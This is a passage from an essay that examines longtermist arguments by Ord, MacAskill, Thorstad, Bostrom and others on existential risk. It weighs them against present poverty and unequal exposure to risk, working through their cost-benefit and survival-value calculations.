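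In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity* (2020), Ord answers the obvious objection that humanity has no single mind or will. He accepts that humanity is not a coherent agent, but replies that neither are companies and countries. Their members disagree and compete, yet we still talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities. Ord does not mean to deny those conflicts, but to ask what people could achieve by acting together and which responsibilities they share.

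That reply works for the question of what we could achieve, because people can ask how everyone might cooperate to prevent a pandemic without supposing that everyone already does. It is weaker on responsibility. A company has a board and a country has a government that can make decisions and be blamed for them, but humanity has no such body. If a few states and firms build a dangerous technology, anyone who says that humanity has been reckless is blaming a farmer in Malawi along with the people who built it.

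Ord anticipates some of this in chapter 2. He writes that most moral questions belong to individuals or to groups smaller than humanity. Even on the largest questions, he says, it can be more important to look at the divisions within humanity and the unequal power and responsibility of its parts. He therefore presents the perspective of humanity as one view among several, to be used occasionally. But he gives no rule for choosing between these views, and the choice matters a great deal when deciding who should pay for safety.

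Ord also reserves the term "existential risk" for threats to humanity as a whole. He grants that the long-term potential of a single country or culture could be destroyed forever, which is much the same idea on a smaller scale.

### Ending injustice "if we survive"

Ord notes in his first chapter that one person in ten lives on less than two dollars a day, and calls this one of the greatest problems of our time. Before the Industrial Revolution the figure was nineteen in twenty, after adjusting for prices. He adds that industrialisation brought exploitative labour and a dramatic rise in inequality between countries, which began to reverse only in the last two decades.

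Ord came to existential risk reluctantly. He had advised the World Health Organization and the World Bank on global health, and found that his money could do hundreds of times as much good for people in poverty as it could for him. He changed focus because he came to think the risks to humanity's future were as real and urgent as present suffering, and more neglected. He adds that future people may have even less power than "the dispossessed of our own time" to guard against the dangers we create.

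This is hard to dispute as a claim about power. A landless labourer can strike or protest, whereas someone born in 2300 can do nothing to influence us. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord suggested giving future generations official representatives, perhaps with seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords. But powerless people aren't necessarily badly off, and people in 2300 may be far richer than anyone today. Ord also told Fitch that future people cannot protect themselves from "never coming to be at all". That treats people who never exist as though they had been left undefended, which person-affecting theorists deny is possible.

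Ord also links survival to justice through the hope that, with enough time, we can end the horrors that still mar the world. He lists racism, sexism, torture and oppression among them, and writes in *The Long Reflection* (2020), a published excerpt from the book, "And we can end them—if we survive." Survival is plainly necessary for justice, since nobody can build a just society after everyone is dead, but Ord's own history of moral progress shows that it is not sufficient. He says that reformers and activists won rights for women, the poor and minorities, and that these rights did not come naturally with prosperity. If so, people who put off that work until humanity is safe may find that the injustices remain. The people now living in extreme poverty would also be dead long before a distant generation abolished it.

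Ord's practice is more balanced than his rhetoric. In a 2019 talk, he said that all his advances and royalties from the book would go to organisations working on the long-term future, while he kept giving from his own income to global health. He favours a portfolio of causes weighted towards the most important ones, and thinks people should be wary of criticising one another for supporting the second-best cause.

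Ord's demands on the world are also modest. *The Precipice* puts the annual budget of the body that upholds the ban on biological weapons at $1.4 million, less than it costs to run an average McDonald's restaurant. Ord proposes that humanity start by spending more on protecting its future than on ice cream. Spending at that level would hardly compete with aid to the poor.

Ord needs that modesty for one of his arguments to work. He considers what follows if we are unsure how much we owe to future generations. If we invest in protecting them and turn out to owe them little, he says, we will have wasted resources that could have gone to other great causes. If we neglect a duty that turns out to be real, the consequences may be irreversible. But the death of a child from malaria because the money went elsewhere is also irreversible. The argument supports raising a very small budget, but by itself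 it can't establish how far to raise it.

### Peace and education as protection

In chapter 6, Ord brings familiar social goals into his framework through what he calls risk factors and security factors. A risk factor makes existential catastrophe more likely without directly causing it, and a security factor makes it less likely. He measures each by how much removing it would change the total risk.

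Ord's main example is war between great powers. He puts the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he said that ruling out a great-power war might remove a tenth of that risk, or about 1.7 percentage points. That is far more than the risk from asteroids, so a diplomat who eases tension between China and America might do more for human survival than an astronomer tracking them. Ord thinks people concerned with existential risk have been too quick to see only the astronomer as one of their own.

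Ord suggests that education, peace and prosperity may all be security factors, and counts economic stagnation as a risk factor. The evidence is less clear for prosperity than for war, because growth pays for safety research but also speeds up the invention of dangerous technologies. His examples do not include equality, though he told Fitch that mass unemployment caused by AI could be a risk factor if it led desperate governments to adopt extreme policies.

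Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Ord immediately called this a "dangerous observation", because people who care about extinction might use it to justify generic work on things that everyone already thinks important. Almost anything affects education or peace a little, and one more person's contribution is likely to be small. He wants these people to look for neglected work aimed at particular risks.

The warning is sensible if the aim is to reduce risk, but it also shows how little the idea protects the poor. Schooling is valued by how much safer it makes the world, and educating the children who need it most may well do the least for human survival. Lessons for future officials in a nuclear-armed state could then rank above lessons for children in a country that threatens nobody.

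### MacAskill on the claims of future people

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, because future people count, there could be a great many of them, and we can make their lives go better. This claim is weaker than the strong longtermism he defended with Greaves.

To argue that future people matter morally, MacAskill imagines dropping a glass bottle on a hiking trail. If a child will later cut herself on the pieces, he should clean them up, whether she comes along next week or in a century. He adds that future people are disenfranchised, so politicians and markets have little reason to consider them. He compares them to groups that earlier societies excluded from moral concern.

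The comparison works for people who will exist whatever we do, or whose place someone else will take. Extinction is different because preventing it ensures that there are children to walk the trail, whereas cleaning up the glass prevents an injury to a child who will walk it anyway.

MacAskill allows that we may have stronger reasons to help our families and fellow citizens, and that we may owe something extra to our contemporaries because we benefit from living alongside them. He claims only that future people matter significantly, not that their interests always deserve the same weight as those of present people. He doesn't say how much extra weight present people should get, so a reader could accept everything in this part of the book and still prioritise fighting malaria over protecting future generations. But the enormous number of future people makes that position hard to keep, unless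 one also limits how far interests can be added up across people.

Like Ord, MacAskill was once sceptical of longtermism because extreme poverty and preventable disease were already harming real people. But in the rest of the book, present inequality appears mostly as evidence for other claims. He compares wellbeing in rich and poor countries to judge whether the world is improving and whether the future is likely to be good. He discusses slavery and the subordination of women to show that values can change. He devotes no chapter to how rich and poor should share the cost of protecting the future, or to what donors could say to the people in poverty they pass over.

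### Abolition and the lock-in of values

MacAskill argues that we can help the future by making sure that civilisation survives or by improving its values and institutions, which he calls changing its trajectory. He judges any lasting change by its significance (how much better or worse it makes the world at a given time), its persistence (how long it lasts) and its contingency (whether it would have happened anyway).

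MacAskill's chief example of a trajectory change is the abolition of slavery. He begins with Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker in Pennsylvania who campaigned against slave-owning by other Quakers. Lay once stood barefoot in the snow outside a meeting and told those who worried about his health that the people they enslaved worked outdoors all winter in thin clothes. In 1758, a year before Lay died, the Quakers of Philadelphia agreed to discipline members who traded in slaves.

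MacAskill argues that economic progress might not have ended slavery on its own, though he acknowledges that historians disagree. Slavery was still profitable when Britain turned against it, and in the 1830s the British government spent £20 million, about 40% of its annual budget, to compensate slave owners. He concludes that if abolitionists had not campaigned as and when they did, slavery might have lasted much longer, or might even be widespread today.

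If he is right, fighting a present injustice can be among the best things anyone does for the far future. But Lay was acting for people who were already enslaved, not trying to improve the far future, and he would have been right to do so even if slavery had been certain to end in 1800 regardless. The £20 million went to the owners, and the people they had enslaved received none of it. By MacAskill's three criteria, that injustice makes little difference to the value of abolition, because the lasting change was the same either way.

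MacAskill worries that a future society might no longer be able to correct itself the way Britain did. Conquerors and rulers have often tried to make their values permanent. China's Qin dynasty, for instance, suppressed rival schools of philosophy, but it soon fell. Advanced AI could make such efforts succeed, because software can copy itself and doesn't age. MacAskill thinks the resulting lock-in of values could be as permanent as extinction.

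MacAskill does not want to lock in today's values. Almost every past generation held some values that we now find abhorrent, and ours is unlikely to be the exception. He therefore recommends a morally exploratory world, with free speech, experiments in government and fairly free migration, so that people can leave bad societies for better ones. He admits that this is paradoxical, because people might have to lock in some institutions to stop anyone from locking in everything else.

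### Happy lives that never begin

MacAskill needs a further argument to show that extinction is worse than the deaths it involves, because many people think that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. Philosophers call this the intuition of neutrality, and MacAskill argues that it leads to a contradiction.

Suppose a woman has a vitamin deficiency. If she conceives now, her child will have a good life but suffer from migraines. If she waits, she will have a different child without them. She could also have no child. According to the intuition, having either child is exactly as good as having none. It follows that the world would be equally good whichever child she had, but surely it is better to have the child without migraines.

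The argument works if "neutral" means "equally good". But a defender of neutrality can say that having a child and having none are not precisely comparable. One option can be better than another even if neither is precisely comparable with a third. For example, one salary can be higher than another even though both are hard to compare with a life of leisure. This avoids the contradiction but makes the theory of value vaguer.

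MacAskill rejects neutrality and concludes that, if future lives would be good enough, their absence is a great loss. He does not infer that anyone must have children, and he opposes restrictions on contraception and abortion. His conclusion is about how good the world is, so it does not require a victim. Everyone shares the loss only in the sense that the world would contain less good, not because each person would bear part of it.

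### From survival to who holds power

*Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays that MacAskill wrote partly with Fin Moorhouse, moves the emphasis away from survival. It starts from the idea that the expected value of the future is the probability that we survive multiplied by how good the future will be if we do.

MacAskill supposes, for illustration, that we have an 80% chance of surviving, and that if we survive we can expect a future only 10% as good as the best we could feasibly achieve. Making survival certain would then add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the expected value. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. By this measure, the failure to flourish is a problem 36 times as large as the risk of not surviving.

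The conclusion depends almost entirely on the 10% figure. If survivors could expect a future 90% as good as the best, certain survival would add 0.18 and the best future only 0.08, so survival would be the larger problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse defend the low figure by arguing that a single moral mistake could remove most of the future's value. A free and prosperous society might, for example, mistreat vast numbers of digital minds that can suffer, much as prosperous societies in the past kept slaves. This is a serious possibility, but the figure remains a guess. The size of a problem also does not determine how much anyone can do about it, and it is easier to see how to screen for a new virus than how to correct a moral mistake that nobody has noticed yet.

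MacAskill develops the same theme with Guive Assadi in *Beyond Existential Risk*, the source of the case in which a world government prevents extinction but makes the future 5% worse. Bostrom's maxipok rule makes most sense if the future will be either close to the best or nearly worthless. MacAskill and Assadi think many futures could fall in between. For instance, groups with different values might divide the resources of space. If groups that would use them well received half, the future might be about half as good as it could have been.

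On this view, it matters enormously who holds power in the coming decades, because the first people to control very capable AI or claim resources beyond the Earth might keep their advantage indefinitely. MacAskill therefore prioritizes preventing a small group from seizing power with AI, and settling in advance how societies will govern space and treat digital minds. These are questions about distribution, and someone who doesn't care about the total number of future lives could still care about all of them.

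MacAskill favors spreading power mainly because he thinks it makes a valuable future more likely. When many groups have a say, they can correct one another's mistakes and strike bargains that give each what it most wants. An egalitarian would object to one people permanently ruling others, even if the rulers had excellent values and governed well. By MacAskill's measure, that future could still be better than one in which everyone shared power equally but used it less wisely.

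## Where the claim of a shared harm is disputed

MacAskill came to think that survival is a smaller problem than what survivors do with their power. David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that making survival likelier may be worth much less than longtermists believe, even on their own assumptions and when adding up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, weighted by probability. He argues that anyone who thinks extinction very likely should expect a short future, which is worth less to protect.

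### The value of one safer century

Thorstad starts from a model that he credits to Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. We get the value of this century only if we survive it, the value of the next only if we survive both, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk is one in six, Ord's estimate for the coming century, the expected value of humanity's future is 5v, or five centuries' worth of value, even though humanity might last a billion years.

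Suppose a project halves this century's risk, to one in twelve, and leaves later risks unchanged. Surviving the century secures v for the century itself and 5v for the future after it, or 6v in all. The project raises the chance of survival by one in twelve, so it is worth v/2, or half a century of human life.

In general, cutting the risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, and survival is worth v/r. The product is f × v, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. Halving a 2% risk is also worth half a century, because it raises the chance of survival less but protects a longer future. Even removing this century's risk completely adds only v.

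If we measure reductions in percentage points instead of fractions, pessimism lowers the value of reducing risk. Taking one point off a risk of one in six is worth 0.06v, while taking one point off a 2% risk is worth 0.5v.

More generous assumptions raise the value of reducing extinction risk by less than one might expect. In the basic model, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century is worth 0.1v. This rises to 0.5v if each century is better than the last by a constant amount, and to 4.5v if value grows with the square of the number of centuries. Without any growth, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth only about 0.56v.

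This does not automatically put poverty first, because a century of human life is still worth a great deal. Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions imply that $100 spent on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10⁻¹². With ten billion lives a century and a total risk of one in six, Thorstad's model gives

10⁻¹² × 6 × 10¹⁰ = 0.06 lives per $100.

Bednets save 0.025 lives per $100. On Thorstad's model, AI safety still saves more, but by 2.4 to one rather than the 4,000 to one of Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. Giving modest extra weight to the worst off would reverse that order. Pandemic preparedness falls to about 0.00001 lives per $100, far behind bednets. However, Greaves and MacAskill assumed only a 0.1% risk from AI. On Ord's figure of 10%, AI safety would save six lives per $100 and lead by 240 to one, provided that $1 billion still averted 1% of the catastrophes. Thorstad's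 model removes most of the advantage, but what remains depends on how much risk the money can avert.

### Whether the danger will pass

Longtermists can answer that the risk will not stay at one in six. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation passes through a "time of perils" between learning to destroy itself and learning to control its powers. If humanity gets through, it might be safe for a very long time. The table applies Thorstad's formula for this case to a risk of one in six and shows the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

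| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% a century | Later risk of 0.01% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.4 | 13.9 | 139 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 3.3 | 32.4 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the later risk were 0.01%, humanity would last about a million years on average, as in Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. So the value becomes very large again only if the danger ends soon and the risk then falls more than a thousandfold.

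Ord expects humanity to become safer as it becomes wiser, acquiring virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. Thorstad thinks this account lacks detail. Unity, for instance, would make governments care about everyone's safety instead of only their own citizens'. But India and China each already have more than 15% of the world's people, so unity would multiply the number of people their governments care about by less than seven.

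Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. But in Aschenbrenner's model the risk comes from consumption, whereas the dangers that worry Ord most come from new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, which the public-good problem gives reason to doubt. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 this century.

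Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. Such an authority may be the quickest route to lasting safety, but it would also give whoever controlled it enormous power over everyone else.

The best reply to Thorstad is that longtermists don't need to be confident that the danger will pass. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post answering him, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or very low chance of surviving a billion years. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, and a 90% chance that it never falls. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 14 centuries, or 140 times as much as in the basic model.

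It would be hard to call a 10% chance unreasonable, but also hard to find evidence for it. One participant in *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, a 2025 forum discussion of Thorstad's work, objects that preventing extinction this year may mostly postpone it. The participant knows of no model of how lower near-term risk leads to lasting safety. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) suggest in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that looking thousands rather than millions of years ahead requires fewer contested assumptions. Better institutions could improve lives over that period even if humanity did not last much longer.

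### Unequal exposure and unequal blame

All these sums treat humanity as a single party that either survives or does not, so they don't distinguish the countries that fight a nuclear war from those that don't. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would cause a famine killing 5.5 billion people in expectation. Shulman's own estimate is lower, though still in the billions, and some scientists doubt that the effects on the climate would be so severe. But the two countries together have only about half a billion people. If the 5.5 billion estimate is right, at least nine in ten of the dead would be people whose governments had not fought the war.

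Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to asking whether a hazard such as climate change could kill everyone by itself, because the damage also depends on how vulnerable societies are, how they respond and what other disasters strike them. That vulnerability often has historical causes. Schmidt and Barrett note that many former colonies still struggle with the dysfunctional institutions that colonisers installed, and that bad institutions are likely to cope worse with major risks.

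Longtermists can accept that a global famine would be worse for people with the smallest reserves of food and money, and argue that this strengthens the case for prevention because those people have the most to gain from it. This is a good reply about unequal exposure, but it doesn't address blame. Even if a catastrophe killed everyone, a few governments or companies might have caused it, so the equal deaths would not justify asking everyone to pay equally for prevention. Ord acknowledges that responsibility is unequal.

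### Money and attention

The philosopher Alice Crary objects to longtermism's effect on other causes. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), she describes longtermism as an outgrowth of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each dollar or hour and at first concentrated on poverty in the global South and animals in factory farms. In *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* (2026), she adds that longtermism encourages people to downplay environmental damage and the harms done by large AI companies, and she quotes Elon Musk as saying of his businesses, "They are philanthropy."

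Thorstad also says that longtermism has drawn charitable money away from global health and poverty. Shulman and Thornley put annual spending on preventing an AI catastrophe at under $100 million. If it costs $4,000 to save a life from malaria, that money would save up to 25,000 people a year. That is a serious loss if the money would otherwise have bought bednets, although rich countries could easily afford both.

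Musk's remark shows that a rich man can present his business as a service to humanity, but not that longtermist arguments have made anyone ignore pollution. Longtermists can also point out that they warn about the dangers of AI more than most people do. Cremer and Kemp make the more specific complaint that *The Precipice* recommends research into making advanced AI safe, instead of delaying it, halting it or putting it under democratic control. If so, a warning that AI endangers everyone could support the development that creates the danger.

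Strong longtermism can change even the purpose of giving money to the poor. A participant in the forum discussion points out that it could favour the best global-health charity because of its long-term benefits, for example if the charity saved the life of a future AI safety researcher. By that reasoning, the charity would have done much less good by saving the child in the next bed, although both children needed help equally.

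### Who defines humanity's potential

Cremer and Kemp mainly criticise the "techno-utopian approach", their name for a combination of total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism (the view that exploring radically enhanced forms of life would be valuable). They argue that this combination shaped the study of existential risk from the start. Under Bostrom's definition, for instance, it would be an existential catastrophe if people lived sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress, even though many people would be glad to leave their descendants such a world.

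Few people seem to combine total utilitarianism with transhumanism. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. They also cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men and the median age was in the early thirties. A 2007 survey of one association is weak evidence about transhumanists today, but it would be surprising if most of the world shared these views. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may still be true. They worry that a small group, based mainly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area and disproportionately funded by very rich people, has growing influence over which risks everyone must bear.

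Ord answers that humanity should first make itself safe and then take time to decide together what kind of future it wants, and he calls this second stage the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify every threat to our potential without first deciding what that potential is. For example, *The Precipice* treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp see no obvious reason why people who value freedom or equality above technology should agree.

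Cremer and Kemp's objection is much weaker for extinction, which would rule out every kind of human future. They accept that most people would want to avoid extinction, and therefore propose separating the study of what might kill everyone from the debate about which societies are worth having. This would preserve the case against extinction, but longtermists would have to win public support for their views on stagnation and lock-in.

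Disagreement about humanity's potential becomes dangerous when safety requires coercion. Cremer and Kemp say that Bostrom, in his work on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", argues for ubiquitous surveillance and policing against existential threats, powers that an authoritarian state could take over. Bostrom himself has warned that fear of catastrophe may encourage oppression. In a 2026 paper on AI, he lists several ways a pause in its development could backfire. The authorities enforcing the pause might build a system of control that pushes the world towards totalitarianism, and an exemption for national security might weaken democratic oversight and make a coup easier.

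Schmidt and Barrett think longtermism conflicts less clearly with equality and democracy than it first appears to. A government that serves a corrupt elite, for instance, may be worse at handling pandemics and international crises. But this gives longtermists a reason to support fair government only as long as fair government is also safer.

### What present citizens have reason to pay for

Many of these disputes would matter less if preventing catastrophes were worthwhile for people already alive. Shulman and Thornley start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is about 17% in a century, or 1.85% in a decade. They assume that such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people, so the average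 American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years. That is ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

The programme they propose would cost under $400 billion and would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test even if it lowered the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. They think half a percentage point is more realistic, which makes the benefits over five times the cost. The benefits are more than 20 times the cost if they use a lower discount rate and value each life saved at $11.8 million, the US Department of Transportation's main figure, instead of $7 million.

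They also argue that a government would gain little by going much further. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of starting an outbreak and, if it does, a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories might halve the first chance and reduce the total to 0.5%. Monitoring sewage for new diseases might then halve the second chance, but that would reduce the total by only another 0.25 percentage points. A strong longtermist government would keep adding measures despite the shrinking gains, and might cut pensions and medical care to pay for them.

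Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to not pushing governments to spend more than citizens are willing to pay. Longtermists may still try to persuade citizens to pay more. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year for refuges in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. But refuges would hardly be a shared form of protection for people now alive, since everyone would pay and very few would get in.

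This is the most persuasive argument for spending more on prevention, because it doesn't depend on any view about people who may never exist. But it compares preventing catastrophes with a rich government's other spending to protect its own citizens. At about $2.2 million per American life saved, the programme is good value compared with road safety but not compared with bednets. The method also values safety by how much people will pay for it, and poor people can't pay as much to avoid the same risk.

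### Superintelligence and the interests of the worst off

Considering only living people can also favour taking a greater risk of extinction. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when it would benefit people now alive to launch an AI far more capable than humans. He assumes that they would otherwise live another 40 years on average. If the launch succeeded, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching immediately, instead of never, increases expected lifespan whenever

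(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that any risk below about 97% is acceptable by this measure. If the AI added only 20 years to life, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting makes sense if it makes the launch safer. Suppose the risk begins at 50% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The best wait under Bostrom's formula is then a little over nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to 19%. Another year of research would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but deaths during that year would offset roughly all of that gain. His later models include discounting, risk aversion and safety tests, and in many of them the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

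People have conflicting interests in when to launch, which the averages do not show. With the same formula and the same initial risk, someone who can expect ten more years of life should want to launch after about four months, when the risk is still 48%. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years, until it is 13%. Bostrom argues that people who are poor, sick or miserable also have reason to prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain.

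Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst off would probably make an earlier launch optimal, and so justify accepting more extinction risk. He does not calculate how much earlier. The conclusion depends on who counts as worst off. The case for waiting grows stronger if people who have lived the fewest years deserve priority, because the young then count for more, or if life beyond about 70 adds little value. Bostrom rejects both views. He thinks that a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old who will both die at 30 have equal claims to a treatment that would let either live to 50.

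Bostrom does not offer this as a complete policy. He leaves out future generations, noting his earlier finding that even very long delays could be best for them if the delays reduced existential risk. People's wishes may also differ from their narrow interests, as when a grandmother would rather wait for her grandchildren's sake. Häggström, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that he finds Bostrom's case for moving quickly abhorrent in present circumstances.

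Still, the paper seriously weakens the idea that everyone has the same interest in preventing extinction. A failed launch would harm everyone equally, killing old and young, rich and poor. But people could reasonably disagree about how much of that risk to accept, because each would be risking a different life for the chance of a better one.

The argument from the worst off also assumes that they would receive the benefits. Bostrom acknowledges that the country leading AI development might gain more than others, but sets this aside. But if a poor person with 40 years left had only a 1% chance of getting the new medicine, and would otherwise live no longer than before, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 25%.
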